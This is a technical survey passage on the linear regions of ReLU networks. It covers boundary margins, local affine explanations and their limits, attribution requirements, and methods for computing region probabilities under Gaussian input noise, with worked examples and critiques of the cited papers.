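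The algorithm works through the layers, computing a bound on how much each pre-activation can change within a ball of radius r around the input. In the first layer, the bound is r times the length of the neuron's weight vector. In later layers, the algorithm combines the coefficients of incoming neurons that follow one affine formula throughout the ball, so opposite effects can cancel. For the other incoming neurons, it adds up the largest possible changes without any cancellation. A neuron cannot switch between active and inactive within the ball if its bound is smaller than the absolute value of its pre-activation at the input.

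For r = 0.2 around (0.8, 0.7), the value of each first-layer neuron can change by at most 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.283. The first neuron's value is 0.5, so it cannot switch, but the second neuron's is 0.1, so it might. The third neuron's value is also 0.1 and can change by at most 0.283 + 2 × 0.283 ≈ 0.849, so it might switch too. This gives C = 2 and a bound of four regions. The true number is three, because the region where only the first neuron is on begins 0.224 away, which is farther than r.

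In their work on region seeding, Wei and colleagues give a lower bound of I + 1 regions for a small convex neighbourhood crossed by the boundaries of I neurons, provided no boundaries coincide or touch in exceptional ways. Here the bound is three, which is the exact number of regions.

Zhu and colleagues applied their bound to small networks trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in MNIST images shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels. As training progressed, more of the training images had a single region in the ball of radius 0.4 around them, so boundaries appeared to move away from the data. But balls around training images tended to have higher bounds than balls around arbitrary points. These results are upper bounds from small networks and very small images, so they are weak evidence about the actual number of regions in larger networks.

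### How far real inputs are from a boundary

For 192 neurons, Hanin and Rolnick found a mean distance to the boundary of 0.002 to 0.008 at random points that matched the mean and variance of each MNIST pixel. Real training and test images gave similar results. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one of 255 grey levels moves an image by about 0.004. This is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, and it is comparable to the mean distance.

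The mean distance rose quickly early in training and then fell more slowly. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the network may learn general patterns first, with larger regions, and then fit smaller regions to individual images.

### Training for larger regions

Since the margin has a formula, a training procedure can try to increase it. Lee and colleagues start from the objective

loss − α × min over j of |z_j| / ||∇z_j||

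which they sum over the training inputs, with α setting the weight of the margin. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by ten does not help, because the pre-activation and its gradient grow together. The boundary itself has to move. In the running example, raising the second neuron's bias from 0 to 0.2 would increase its distance from (0.8, 0.7) from 0.071 to 0.212. But it would also change f there from 0.3 to −0.1, so the other weights would have to compensate if 0.3 was the correct output.

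This objective is hard to optimize because it divides by the gradient's length and because its minimum counts only the nearest neuron at each input. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smoother objective modelled on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap. They applied the method to residual networks for images and recurrent networks for sequences.

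*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses a similar training method, but to guarantee that small changes to an input don't change the prediction. The method increases each training point's distance from its region's boundary and from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The classifier is affine inside a region, so the distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate. The prediction cannot change within a radius equal to the smaller of the two distances. Ordinary training left regions too small for useful guarantees, even in networks with one hidden layer.

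Training can also aim for smaller regions. In region seeding, Wei and colleagues penalize large pre-activations early in training to draw boundaries towards the data, then gradually remove the penalty. They report more regions on toy data, and faster early progress with similar final accuracy on ImageNet images. They wanted a more flexible function, but more boundaries near the data would generally mean smaller margins for explanations.

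### Robust models and steadier gradients

A model is locally robust if small changes to an input do not alter its predicted class. This differs from having a stable gradient. Lee and colleagues point out that a gradient can be large yet constant over a wide area, and that a large gradient makes the prediction easier to change. However, training for robust predictions often makes gradients more stable too.

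Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, use decision boundaries to explain the consequences for attribution. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it shows which features separate the classes. In a ReLU network, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the local affine map applied everywhere, but the real boundary may be elsewhere.

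Suppose the running example classifies inputs by whether f is positive. At the input (0.7, 0.8), the gradient is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the line x1 + x2 = 1. This line is 0.354 from the input, but the nearest point of the decision boundary is (0.77, 0.59), only 0.221 away in the neighbouring region, where the gradient is (−1, 3). The two gradients give x1 scores of opposite sign.

The disagreement is limited if the gradient changes slowly. Wang and colleagues call an attribution g locally robust at x if, for every x′ within some radius,

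||g(x′) − g(x)|| ≤ λ ||x′ − x||

If the nearest decision boundary lies within that radius, the gradient at x differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most λ times the distance from x to the boundary. This bound follows from the definition, so the argument depends on λ being small. In a ReLU network, λ must be at least the size of the gradient's jump at the nearest region boundary, divided by the margin. At (0.7, 0.8) the jump has length 2.83 and the margin is 0.071, so λ is at least 40. A small λ therefore requires small jumps or wide margins. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that training for robust predictions tends to produce robust attributions.

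Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, the average difference was about 60 for a standard network and 1.23 for a robustly trained one. On ImageNet, it was 8.48 for the standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. Differences as large as 60 cannot come from vectors scaled to length one, so these figures combine differences in direction and length, and shorter gradients in the robust networks could account for part of the drop. The boundary points are also approximate. Finding the nearest decision boundary is NP-hard because it may lie many regions away, so Wang and colleagues used the closest point that several adversarial attacks could find. The margin avoids this difficulty because it involves only one region.

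### What the margin leaves out

The margin does not reflect how much the affine function changes at the nearest boundary. The extra neuron ReLU(x1 − 0.75) has an output weight of only 0.001, so it barely affects the gradient, but it would still reduce the margin at (0.8, 0.7) from 0.071 to 0.05. The boundary at distance 0.071 matters far more to the explanation because the score for x1 changes sign across it.

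*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) directly bounds the change in an attribution. For a small enough step of length ε, the basic bound is ε times the largest rate at which the attribution changes in any direction. For gradient attributions, that rate comes from the network's second derivatives, which are zero inside every region of a ReLU network, so the bound would be zero even for a step that crosses a boundary. The paper therefore replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, and reports that the bounds held in over 10 million attacks. The guarantee applies to the smoothed network, and the original network's attributions can still jump at a boundary.

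The margin also does not indicate how likely a crossing is. It is the distance to the nearest boundary along the most direct path, and few random disturbances point that way. With 784 input dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length along any one chosen direction, so an input with a margin of 0.005 may need a random step of about 0.14 to reach that particular boundary. Other boundaries slightly farther away could still make a crossing likely, but they do not affect the margin. The probability of leaving the region depends on all the boundaries the noise can reach and on the distribution of the noise.

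## Using the local linear function as an explanation

On the region that contains an input x, a ReLU network with d features computes

f(x) = a·x + c = a_1 x_1 + ... + a_d x_d + c

where a holds the weights of the local affine map and c is its constant. The formula splits the output exactly into one term for each feature and one term that belongs to no feature. In the running example at (0.8, 0.7), where f = −x1 + 3x2 − 1, the terms are −0.8, 2.1 and −1, which sum to the output, 0.3.

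There are two common ways to turn this formula into an attribution. The gradient scores each feature by its weight, and gradient times input scores it by its weight multiplied by its value. A change of units affects only the gradient. If x1 were a length in metres and someone recorded it in millimetres, its value would become 800 and its weight −0.001, but the product would still be −0.8. But gradient times input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, however large its weight, so if black pixels have the value zero, they can never count for or against a prediction.

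Like the gradient, the terms can change abruptly at a boundary:

| Input | Gates | Term for x1 | Term for x2 | Constant | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.7) | (1, 1) | −0.8 | 2.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| (0.74, 0.76) | (1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.76 | −1 | 0.5 |

The output rises by only 0.2 between these two inputs, but the term for x1 rises by 1.54 and the term for x2 falls by 1.34.

### Where the constant goes

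The constant is the sum of the neurons' biases, each multiplied by the total weight of the open paths from its neuron to the output. A network without biases therefore has a constant of zero everywhere, so gradient times input accounts for its whole output. In the example, the feature terms sum to 1.3, and the constant accounts for the difference between that sum and 0.3.

The constant also depends on where each feature's zero is set. If someone measured x1 from 0.5 instead of 0, its value would be 0.3 and the terms would be −0.3, 2.1 and −1.5, although the network would behave as before. Switching a temperature from Celsius to kelvin changes the constant in the same way.

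Methods differ in how they treat the constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) explains a prediction by the local linear function's weights alone. Sudjianto and colleagues give the constant its own importance score, alongside the features' scores. Another option is to explain the difference between the output at x and the output at a baseline input x′. If the same linear function applies to both inputs, the constant cancels and feature j gets the score a_j(x_j − x′_j).

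*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that three common requirements permit only these scores for an affine function. Completeness requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′). Sensitivity requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of functions to be the same weighted sum of their scores. If a function depends on a single feature, the other features score zero by sensitivity, so by completeness that feature's score is the whole difference. An affine function is a sum of such functions and a constant, so by linearity its scores are the sums of their scores.

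Without a baseline, these requirements conflict. For a function that always equals 5, every feature would have to get a score of zero, but the scores would also have to sum to 5.

For curved functions, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the scores depart from this rule by at most a multiple of the largest second derivative. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the network and then reducing the smoothing toward zero. But the second derivatives at the boundaries then grow without limit, so the bound gives little information about a network with several regions.

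The choice of baseline can also change the sign of a score. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), where f is 0, the scores in the example are −0.3 and 0.6. With (1, 0.7), where f is 0.1, they are 0.2 and 0. Both pairs have the correct sum, but the score for x1 changes from negative to positive. The baseline (0, 0) lies in a different region, where the constant is zero. For this baseline, the weights at (0.8, 0.7) give scores that sum to 1.3, although the outputs differ by only 0.3. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, gives scores with the correct sum.

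### Formulas for the regions that contain data

OpenBox, a method by Chu and colleagues, turns a trained classifier into a list of local formulas. It finds the region that contains each training input and, if the region is not yet on the list, adds that region's weights, constant and inequalities. Each class has its own row of weights, and the softmax function turns the resulting class scores into probabilities. The list covers only regions that contain training data, but a user can add to it when a new input falls elsewhere.

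Aletheia, a toolkit by Sudjianto and colleagues, creates the same kind of list. It also ranks the features by averaging each feature's squared weight over all the regions, with regions that contain more training inputs counting more.

Re3, short for ReLU Region Reasoning, computes the affine map for one input at a time. For any given input, it computes the same map as OpenBox. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents Re3 as needing less computation than OpenBox and describes OpenBox as listing every region, which OpenBox's algorithm does not do.

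The number of formulas varies greatly with the network and the data:

| Source | Data | Features | Hidden neurons | Training inputs | Regions that contain them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Images of coats and pullovers | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 23 |
| Chu and colleagues | Images of ankle boots and bags | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 78 |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | Points on two noisy circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 |
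| Sudjianto and colleagues | Consumer credit records | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |
| Barua and colleagues | E-mails, one hidden layer | 57 | 8 | about 3,700 | 195 |
| Barua and colleagues | E-mails, three hidden layers | 57 | 28 | about 3,700 | 1,981 |

In the credit data, almost every training input has its own region and therefore its own linear formula. Sudjianto and colleagues found that 98.2% of these regions contained training inputs from only one class, and they question whether formulas from such small regions are reliable. The training data in a single-class region show which class to predict but give little information about which features should raise or lower the score. The formula's weights may therefore be largely a by-product of training, even though they exactly describe how the network computes its score in that region.

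A list that covers the training data can also miss many of the formulas that apply to new inputs. Barua and colleagues found that the test e-mails fell into 507 regions of the three-layer e-mail network, and 235 of those regions contained no training e-mails. Their networks for MNIST digits had nearly one region per image. The number of regions fell by half or more when a convolutional network first reduced each image to 128 values, but the weights then applied to those values rather than to pixels.

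### Comparisons with LIME and SHAP

Many explanation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. SHAP averages the effect of each feature over combinations of the others. Both usually rely on random sampling.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each pair of clothing classes. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly. LIME's predictions differed from those probabilities, greatly for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. They also compared the explanation of each image with that of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave the two images identical weights in about half of the cases, because they shared a region. LIME's explanations were less similar throughout. But these networks had only ten hidden neurons, and neighbouring inputs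 would rarely share a region in a network like the one for the credit data.

Barua and colleagues took 15 test inputs from each of five datasets and explained each input 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 has no random step, so it necessarily ranked the features the same way every time, which gives a rank correlation of 1 between runs. The average correlation was between 0.09 and 0.73 for LIME and between 0.51 and 0.94 for SHAP. Because the inputs stayed the same across runs, the test did not measure whether a small change in an input would change its explanation.

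They also treat agreement with LIME and SHAP as support for Re3. On the e-mail data, the rank correlation with LIME was only 0.48 to 0.61. However, LIME's rankings for these e-mails correlated at just 0.09 between runs, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against Re3.

### Merging regions into fewer formulas

Sudjianto and colleagues reduce long lists of formulas by merging regions:

1. Find the centre of the training inputs in each region and link the region to those with the nearest centres.
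2. Repeatedly join linked regions or groups whose weights and constants are similar.
3. Absorb each group with few training inputs, for example fewer than 30, into the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear model to the training data in each group.

The last step replaces the network's own formulas, so the merged model only approximates the network. The two can be compared by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Over 100 repetitions on the credit data, merging left an average of 1.6 groups, and the merged model's test AUC was 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the network, so a single logistic regression would often have been enough. On the two-circles data, merging left about nine groups and lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

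They also applied the method to home loans, using a network with ten hidden neurons to predict defaults. Merging reduced its 62 regions to three groups and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group contained 85% of the loans, and its predictions depended mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. In a group where 90% of the borrowers defaulted, the most important feature was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

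These findings describe three new regression models and may not hold for the network those models replaced. Sudjianto and colleagues also calculate p-values and confidence intervals for merged models. The same data determined the groups, so these calculations probably overstate how certain the results are.

### Attributions that use every region

Exact formulas can also contribute to an attribution that covers the whole input space. Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume every feature lies between 0 and 1. They begin with indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. For each feature j and input x, the user chooses a measure μ, which assigns a weight to every part of the input space. Feature j's score for an indicator function is the weight μ assigns to that function's box.

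Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Linearity, together with an assumption of continuity, therefore determines the score for a whole network, which is the integral of f with respect to the measure. For a ReLU network, the integral becomes a sum over the regions P:

φ_j(x) = sum over P of μ(P) × (a_P · m_P + c_P)

Here a_P and c_P are the region's weights and constant, and m_P is its centre of mass under the measure. The formula holds because the average of an affine function over a region equals the function's value at the region's centre of mass.

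One choice of measure keeps feature j at its actual value and spreads the weight evenly over all values of the other features. For x1 = 0.8 in the running example, this averages f along the line from (0.8, 0) to (0.8, 1), which passes through three regions:

| Gates | Range of x2 | Weight | x2 at the centre | f at the centre | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.28 |
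| (1, 1) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.18 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

The score for x1 is the total, −0.32. The same calculation for x2 = 0.7 gives 0.155.

The score reduces to different known methods depending on the measure over the other features. If these features follow their joint distribution in the data, the score is the partial dependence, a standard summary of a feature's average effect. If they follow their distribution among inputs with the same value of x_j, the score is a conditional expectation, which gives little weight to unrealistic combinations of feature values. Another measure recovers the coefficients of a linear function with no constant term.

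The constant now affects every score. Adding 1 to the example network's output everywhere would raise both scores by 1, although neither feature would have more influence. This breaks the sensitivity requirement. Of the three earlier requirements, Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately keep only linearity.

The input gradient does not fit this framework because it can violate the continuity assumption, which requires a feature's score to converge as one function approaches another. Suppose we add a ripple to a network's output that rises by 0.001 over a distance of 0.0001. The output changes by at most 0.001, but the gradient changes by 10 where the ripple rises. Two networks can therefore make almost identical predictions and have very different local formulas, even though each formula describes its own network exactly.

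### Groups of regions as units of meaning

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network through its internal workings. They usually describe it in terms of individual neurons or directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions often have clearer meanings, but lengthening a vector of activations without changing its direction can turn ReLUs in later layers on or off and change the prediction.

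Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose groups of nearby regions with similar affine maps as the basic units. They apply the idea to a hidden layer's activation space, which the gates of later layers divide into regions. They expect neighbouring regions to have similar maps because only one gate differs, provided no weights are unusually large. In the running example, an output weight of −2 is enough to reverse the sign of x1's weight when one gate changes. The merging method in Aletheia avoids this assumption by comparing the weights directly.

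Black and colleagues tested three predictions, one of which was that regions would have clearer meanings than directions. To test it, they grouped similar activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. Most groups had a single recognizable meaning, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping by on/off patterns alone also worked. But most of the directions they extracted from the activations with a standard statistical method had a single meaning too, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer regions.

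They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To test this, they counted the gates that differed between two images in InceptionV1 and divided by the distance between the images' activations. This boundary density was lower between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

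The remaining prediction was that lengthening or shortening a vector of activations would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original vector and zero, but lengthening the vectors often changed the class where there were few boundaries. The researchers concluded that dense boundaries might mark only the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

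Black and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Their descriptions apply only locally, and they had no way to divide the descriptions into features that a person could understand separately.

### What exactness guarantees

A local formula is exact only inside its region, so it may be wrong about changes that move the input outside it. In the running example, setting x1 to zero moves the input to (0, 0.7), where both neurons are off and the output drops from 0.3 to 0. The local formula predicts a rise to 1.1 instead, because its term for x1 is −0.8. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this term that the value of x1 was lowering the output.

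Barua and colleagues estimated how far the measurements of iris flowers could change before the local linear function for each flower stopped applying. In a three-layer network, the median distance was 0.109 standard deviations, and only 6.7% of the test flowers had a distance of at least 0.5. But the calculation divides each pre-activation by the length of the neuron's own weight vector, which gives a distance in input space only for the first layer. For the third neuron of the extended example at (0.8, 0.7), it would give 0.045, although the boundary is 0.032 away. A change that appears to stay within the region could therefore cross a boundary.

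How well a formula works outside its region also depends on the data. Sudjianto and colleagues applied the formulas of the largest regions to all the training inputs. For the two circles, the top five formulas had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.92 in their own regions but about 0.50 overall, no better than chance. For the credit data, the formulas of six of the ten largest regions did better overall than in their own regions.

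The formula also leaves out the conditions under which it applies. In the example, x1 has a weight of −1 only because x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2, and these conditions are as much a part of the decision as the weights. Chu and colleagues therefore also examine the weights in the inequalities that define the region, after removing redundant inequalities. Both sets of weights describe the network's calculations, but they do not show that changing a feature in the real world would change the outcome.

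In a classifier, the weights of a single class can be misleading even within a region, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding 5x1 to every class score would leave the predictions unchanged but raise the weight of x1 by 5 for every class. The difference between two classes' weights is therefore a better explanation of why the network scored one class above the other.

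The terms are also exact only for the score, not for the probability. Barua and colleagues multiply each feature's term by the local slope of the softmax function and describe the results as exact contributions to the probability. But the slope changes with the score. Suppose a two-class network has a score of 3, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.95. This is 0.45 higher than the probability at a score of zero, but if all the terms are multiplied by the slope at 3, they add up to only 0.14.

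Exact weights may make no sense to a person. Chu and colleagues found that the weights for coats and pullovers formed a cluttered image. They trained another network with constraints that favoured non-negative weights and set many of them to zero. Its weights clearly highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers. Its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary logistic regression.

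Setting the pixels with the largest weights to zero in the test images changed the constrained network's predictions more than removing the pixels that LIME ranked highest. However, the test favoured a local formula, because more than 98% of this network's training images lay in a single region.

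## The probability of each region when the input is noisy

The probability that noise moves an input out of its region depends on how the noise is distributed, whereas the margin does not. A common choice is to model the input with a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ), where μ is the recorded input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature's error, and the other entries describe how the errors vary together.

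A random input has a random activation pattern. The region distribution gives each pattern g the probability that the input falls in its region:

P(g) = integral of the input's density over the region of g

Every input belongs to exactly one region, so the probabilities sum to 1. An activation pattern that no input produces has probability zero. The distribution gives the probability that the network applies each of its affine functions. If two regions share a function, the probability of that function is the sum of the two regions' probabilities.

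### The running example with noise

Suppose each feature of the input (0.8, 0.7) has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2 are then Gaussian too, with means of 0.5 and 0.1. Each has a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and therefore a standard deviation of 0.141. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, the gate probabilities are

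P(z1 on) = Φ(0.5 / 0.141) = 0.9998

P(z2 on) = Φ(0.1 / 0.141) = 0.760

When the noise in each feature is independent and has the same standard deviation, the argument of Φ for a first-layer neuron is the distance from the input to the neuron's boundary, divided by that standard deviation. The second neuron's boundary is 0.071 from the input, or 0.71 standard deviations.

The covariance of z1 and z2 is 0.01 times the product of their weight vectors, (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the gate probabilities can simply be multiplied:

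| Gates (z1, z2) | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.760 | (−1, 3) |
| (1, 0) | 0.240 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.00015 | (−2, 2) |
| (0, 0) | 0.00005 | (0, 0) |

So the score for x1 is −1 with probability 0.76 and 1 with probability 0.24. If the noise is measurement error, this calculation treats the true input as following a Gaussian distribution around the recorded one, which is reasonable only if we have no other information about where the true input lies.

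### From polytopes to orthants

Most weight vectors are not perpendicular to each other, so the gates are usually dependent. The probability of a pattern is then an integral over a polytope with slanted faces, and computing it usually requires specialized sampling methods. Chaudhari and Moura turn this integral into a more standard problem.

Choose a pattern g and use its gates in the recursion for C_l and d_l. Then stack the matrices for all the hidden layers into one matrix C, and the vectors into one vector d. This gives one long vector with an entry for each hidden neuron:

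h = C x + d

The signs of h match g exactly when the network's pattern is g. Inside the region of g, h contains the network's actual pre-activations, so its signs match g. Elsewhere, the entries for later layers may be wrong because they are computed with the gates of g, but the first-layer entries are correct for every input. If the first-layer signs match g, the first layer has the gates of g, so the second-layer entries are correct too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

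An affine function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so

h ~ N(Cμ + d, C Σ Cᵀ)

The vectors with a given list of signs form an orthant, which is a quarter of the plane in two dimensions and an eighth of the space in three. The probability of g, P(g), is therefore the probability that a Gaussian vector falls in that orthant. If the input follows a mixture of Gaussians, P(g) is the weighted sum of their orthant probabilities. A mixture can approximate almost any distribution, so the method can also describe a whole dataset.

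In a network with one hidden layer, all patterns share C and d and differ only in the orthant. In a deeper network, C and d also depend on the pattern, so each pattern can require a different Gaussian.

### Singular covariances

Adding the second-layer neuron z3 = ReLU(z1) − 2 ReLU(z2) − 0.2 to the example creates a complication. For the pattern (1, 1, 1), C has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 3). The covariance matrix of h is 0.01 times

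| | z1 | z2 | z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| z3 | 2 | −4 | 10 |

The third row of C equals the first minus twice the second, so z1 and z2 determine z3. The covariance matrix is therefore singular. It has no inverse, so the usual formula for a Gaussian density does not apply. The three pre-activations always lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. The probability that they fall in a given orthant still exists, but it has to be calculated on that plane.

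Chaudhari and Moura note that the covariance is singular whenever hidden neurons outnumber inputs. It is also singular in every network with two or more hidden layers, however many inputs there are, because the first-layer pre-activations determine all the later ones once the gates are fixed. The formal result assumes an invertible covariance, so as written it covers only networks with one hidden layer. The argument about signs does not need that assumption, so the orthant probability is still correct for deeper networks.

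One remedy is to rewrite h in terms of fewer variables. In the example, z1 and z2 are enough, and (1, 1, 1) occurs when z2 > 0 and z1 > 2z2 + 0.2. Integrating over this area gives a probability of 0.385. The area is no longer an orthant, so some of the simplification is lost, but the integral may still have far fewer dimensions than the input. A network with 784 inputs and 16 neurons in its first layer needs only 16 variables.

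A cruder remedy is to ignore the covariances and multiply the gate probabilities. Chaudhari and Moura found that this works reasonably well in practice. In the example, it gives 0.9998 × 0.760 × 0.624 = 0.474 for (1, 1, 1) instead of 0.385, and 0.286 for (1, 1, 0) instead of 0.375. The error can also be measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Piecewise Linear Transformation* (Krapf, Hagn and colleagues, 2024) proves that the distance between the approximation and the true distribution is always 1 if a layer has more neurons than inputs and every neuron has a non-zero weight. This is because the true distribution lies entirely on a lower-dimensional surface, to which the approximation gives zero probability. The orthant probabilities may still be fairly close. In the example, they are off by about 0.09,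 although the Hellinger distance is 1.

### Calculating one probability

The standard algorithm for orthant probabilities in more than ten dimensions is GHK, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane. It draws each variable in turn from the part of its distribution with the required sign, and multiplies the probabilities of those parts. Ridgway (2014), in *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension*, studied GHK on a chain of variables in which each depends on the one before. The variance of the estimate relative to the probability grew exponentially with the number of variables. Ridgway proposed a method that repeatedly discards unpromising samples and copies promising ones.

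Memory is another limit. *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2016) compared several programs and found that the most efficient one could not handle more than 1,000 dimensions. Two others ran out of memory beyond 4,000 and 5,000 dimensions, respectively. These limits apply to computing the probability of a single orthant, whereas a region distribution needs a probability for every activation pattern.

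Direct sampling is much simpler. A program adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and counts how often each pattern occurs. With 10,000 copies, the estimate for a pattern with probability 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.004, regardless of the number of neurons. Sampling works well as long as a few patterns account for most of the probability. A pattern with a probability of one in a billion will probably not appear in any of the copies, and if all the patterns are that rare, almost every copy will have a different one.

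### Searching for likely patterns

Checking all 2^N patterns of a network with N hidden neurons is feasible only for tiny networks. Chaudhari and Moura therefore search for the likely ones, layer by layer, without drawing samples:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer pre-activation, and from these the gate probability Φ(mean / standard deviation).
2. Calculate each gate's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. If it is below a threshold, fix the gate in its likelier state.
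3. List every combination of the remaining, open gates. With k open gates there are 2^k combinations, and each starts a branch of the search.
4. In each branch, use the chosen gates to calculate C and d for the next layer, and the mean Cμ + d and covariance C Σ Cᵀ of its pre-activations. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every hidden layer has its gates.

In the running example, the first gate has an entropy of 0.003 bits and the second 0.79 bits. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the search fixes the first gate as on and allows the second to be either on or off. It returns (1, 1) and (1, 0), which together have a probability of 0.9998.

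The pruning works because a pattern is at most as likely as its least likely gate state. If a gate is off with probability 0.0002, all the patterns in which it is off have a combined probability of 0.0002. The printed pseudocode for this step mistakenly divides the mean by the variance instead of the standard deviation. For the second gate, that would give Φ(0.1 / 0.02), which is almost 1, so the search would discard a region whose probability is 0.24.

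Step 4 is also less accurate than it appears. Choosing a branch restricts the input to the part of the space where the earlier gates have the chosen values, so the input's distribution is a Gaussian cut off at the boundaries of that part. The search ignores the cut-off and uses the mean and covariance of the whole Gaussian. Many methods for tracking noise through a network similarly treat the inputs to every activation function as Gaussian. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) notes that this is an approximation after the first hidden layer.

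The omission can change the result. Suppose the recorded input is (0.7, 0.8), where z1 has a mean of 0.5 and z2 a mean of −0.1. In the branch where both first-layer gates are on, z3 equals z1 − 2z2 − 0.2, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.316. The search therefore gives the third gate a 0.94 probability of being on. But z2 must be positive in this branch, which makes z3 smaller, and the correct probability is 0.77. If the search fixed every gate whose probability exceeded 0.9, it would fix this gate as on and miss the region (1, 1, 0), which has a probability of 0.056.

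The cut-off also affects the network's output. Chaudhari and Moura state that for Gaussian inputs the output is a mixture of truncated Gaussians, one for each region. This is true when each region's affine map is one-to-one, but not generally when a network has fewer outputs than inputs. At (0.8, 0.7), the output in the region (1, 1) is z1 − 2z2, which can take any value, so truncating its Gaussian removes nothing and leaves the mean at 0.3. The correct mean within the region is 0.18, because z2 must be positive. Chaudhari and Moura's orthant formula for the output's density avoids this error by keeping the pre-activations in the integral.

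### Tests on half-moons and digits

Chaudhari and Moura first tested their formulas on the moons dataset, two interlocking half-circles of points. The network had two inputs and three hidden layers of four neurons each, so they could check all 4,096 patterns. They picked two test points, added Gaussian noise and compared the calculated probabilities with the frequencies in one million random samples. The plotted values agreed closely.

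They then fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to each class and used these mixtures to calculate the classifier's error rates. The calculated false positive rate was 14.49%, compared with 13.10% from sampling, and the calculated false negative rate was 8.76%, compared with 9.78% from sampling. Imperfect mixtures could explain these differences even if the region probabilities were exact.

To test the search, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on MNIST digits. They modelled the images of each digit as one Gaussian, ran the search, and measured coverage, which is the share of the digit's test images whose patterns were on the resulting list. Their threshold is a distance from 0.5, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves a gate open if its probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. (They equate this with an entropy of 0.92 bits, but the correct figure is 0.97.)

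| Threshold | Probabilities of open gates | Entropy at the cut-off, in bits | Coverage, lowest to highest digit | Average over digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.83 |

Even with the widest threshold, the list for the digit 2 missed 37% of the test images. The results do not include the lengths of the lists, so coverage is hard to interpret. A limit of ten, apparently on the number of open gates per layer, kept the search manageable, but three layers with ten open gates each would still produce about a billion patterns. However, this test is harder than explaining one prediction, because the images of a digit vary much more than noisy copies of a single image.

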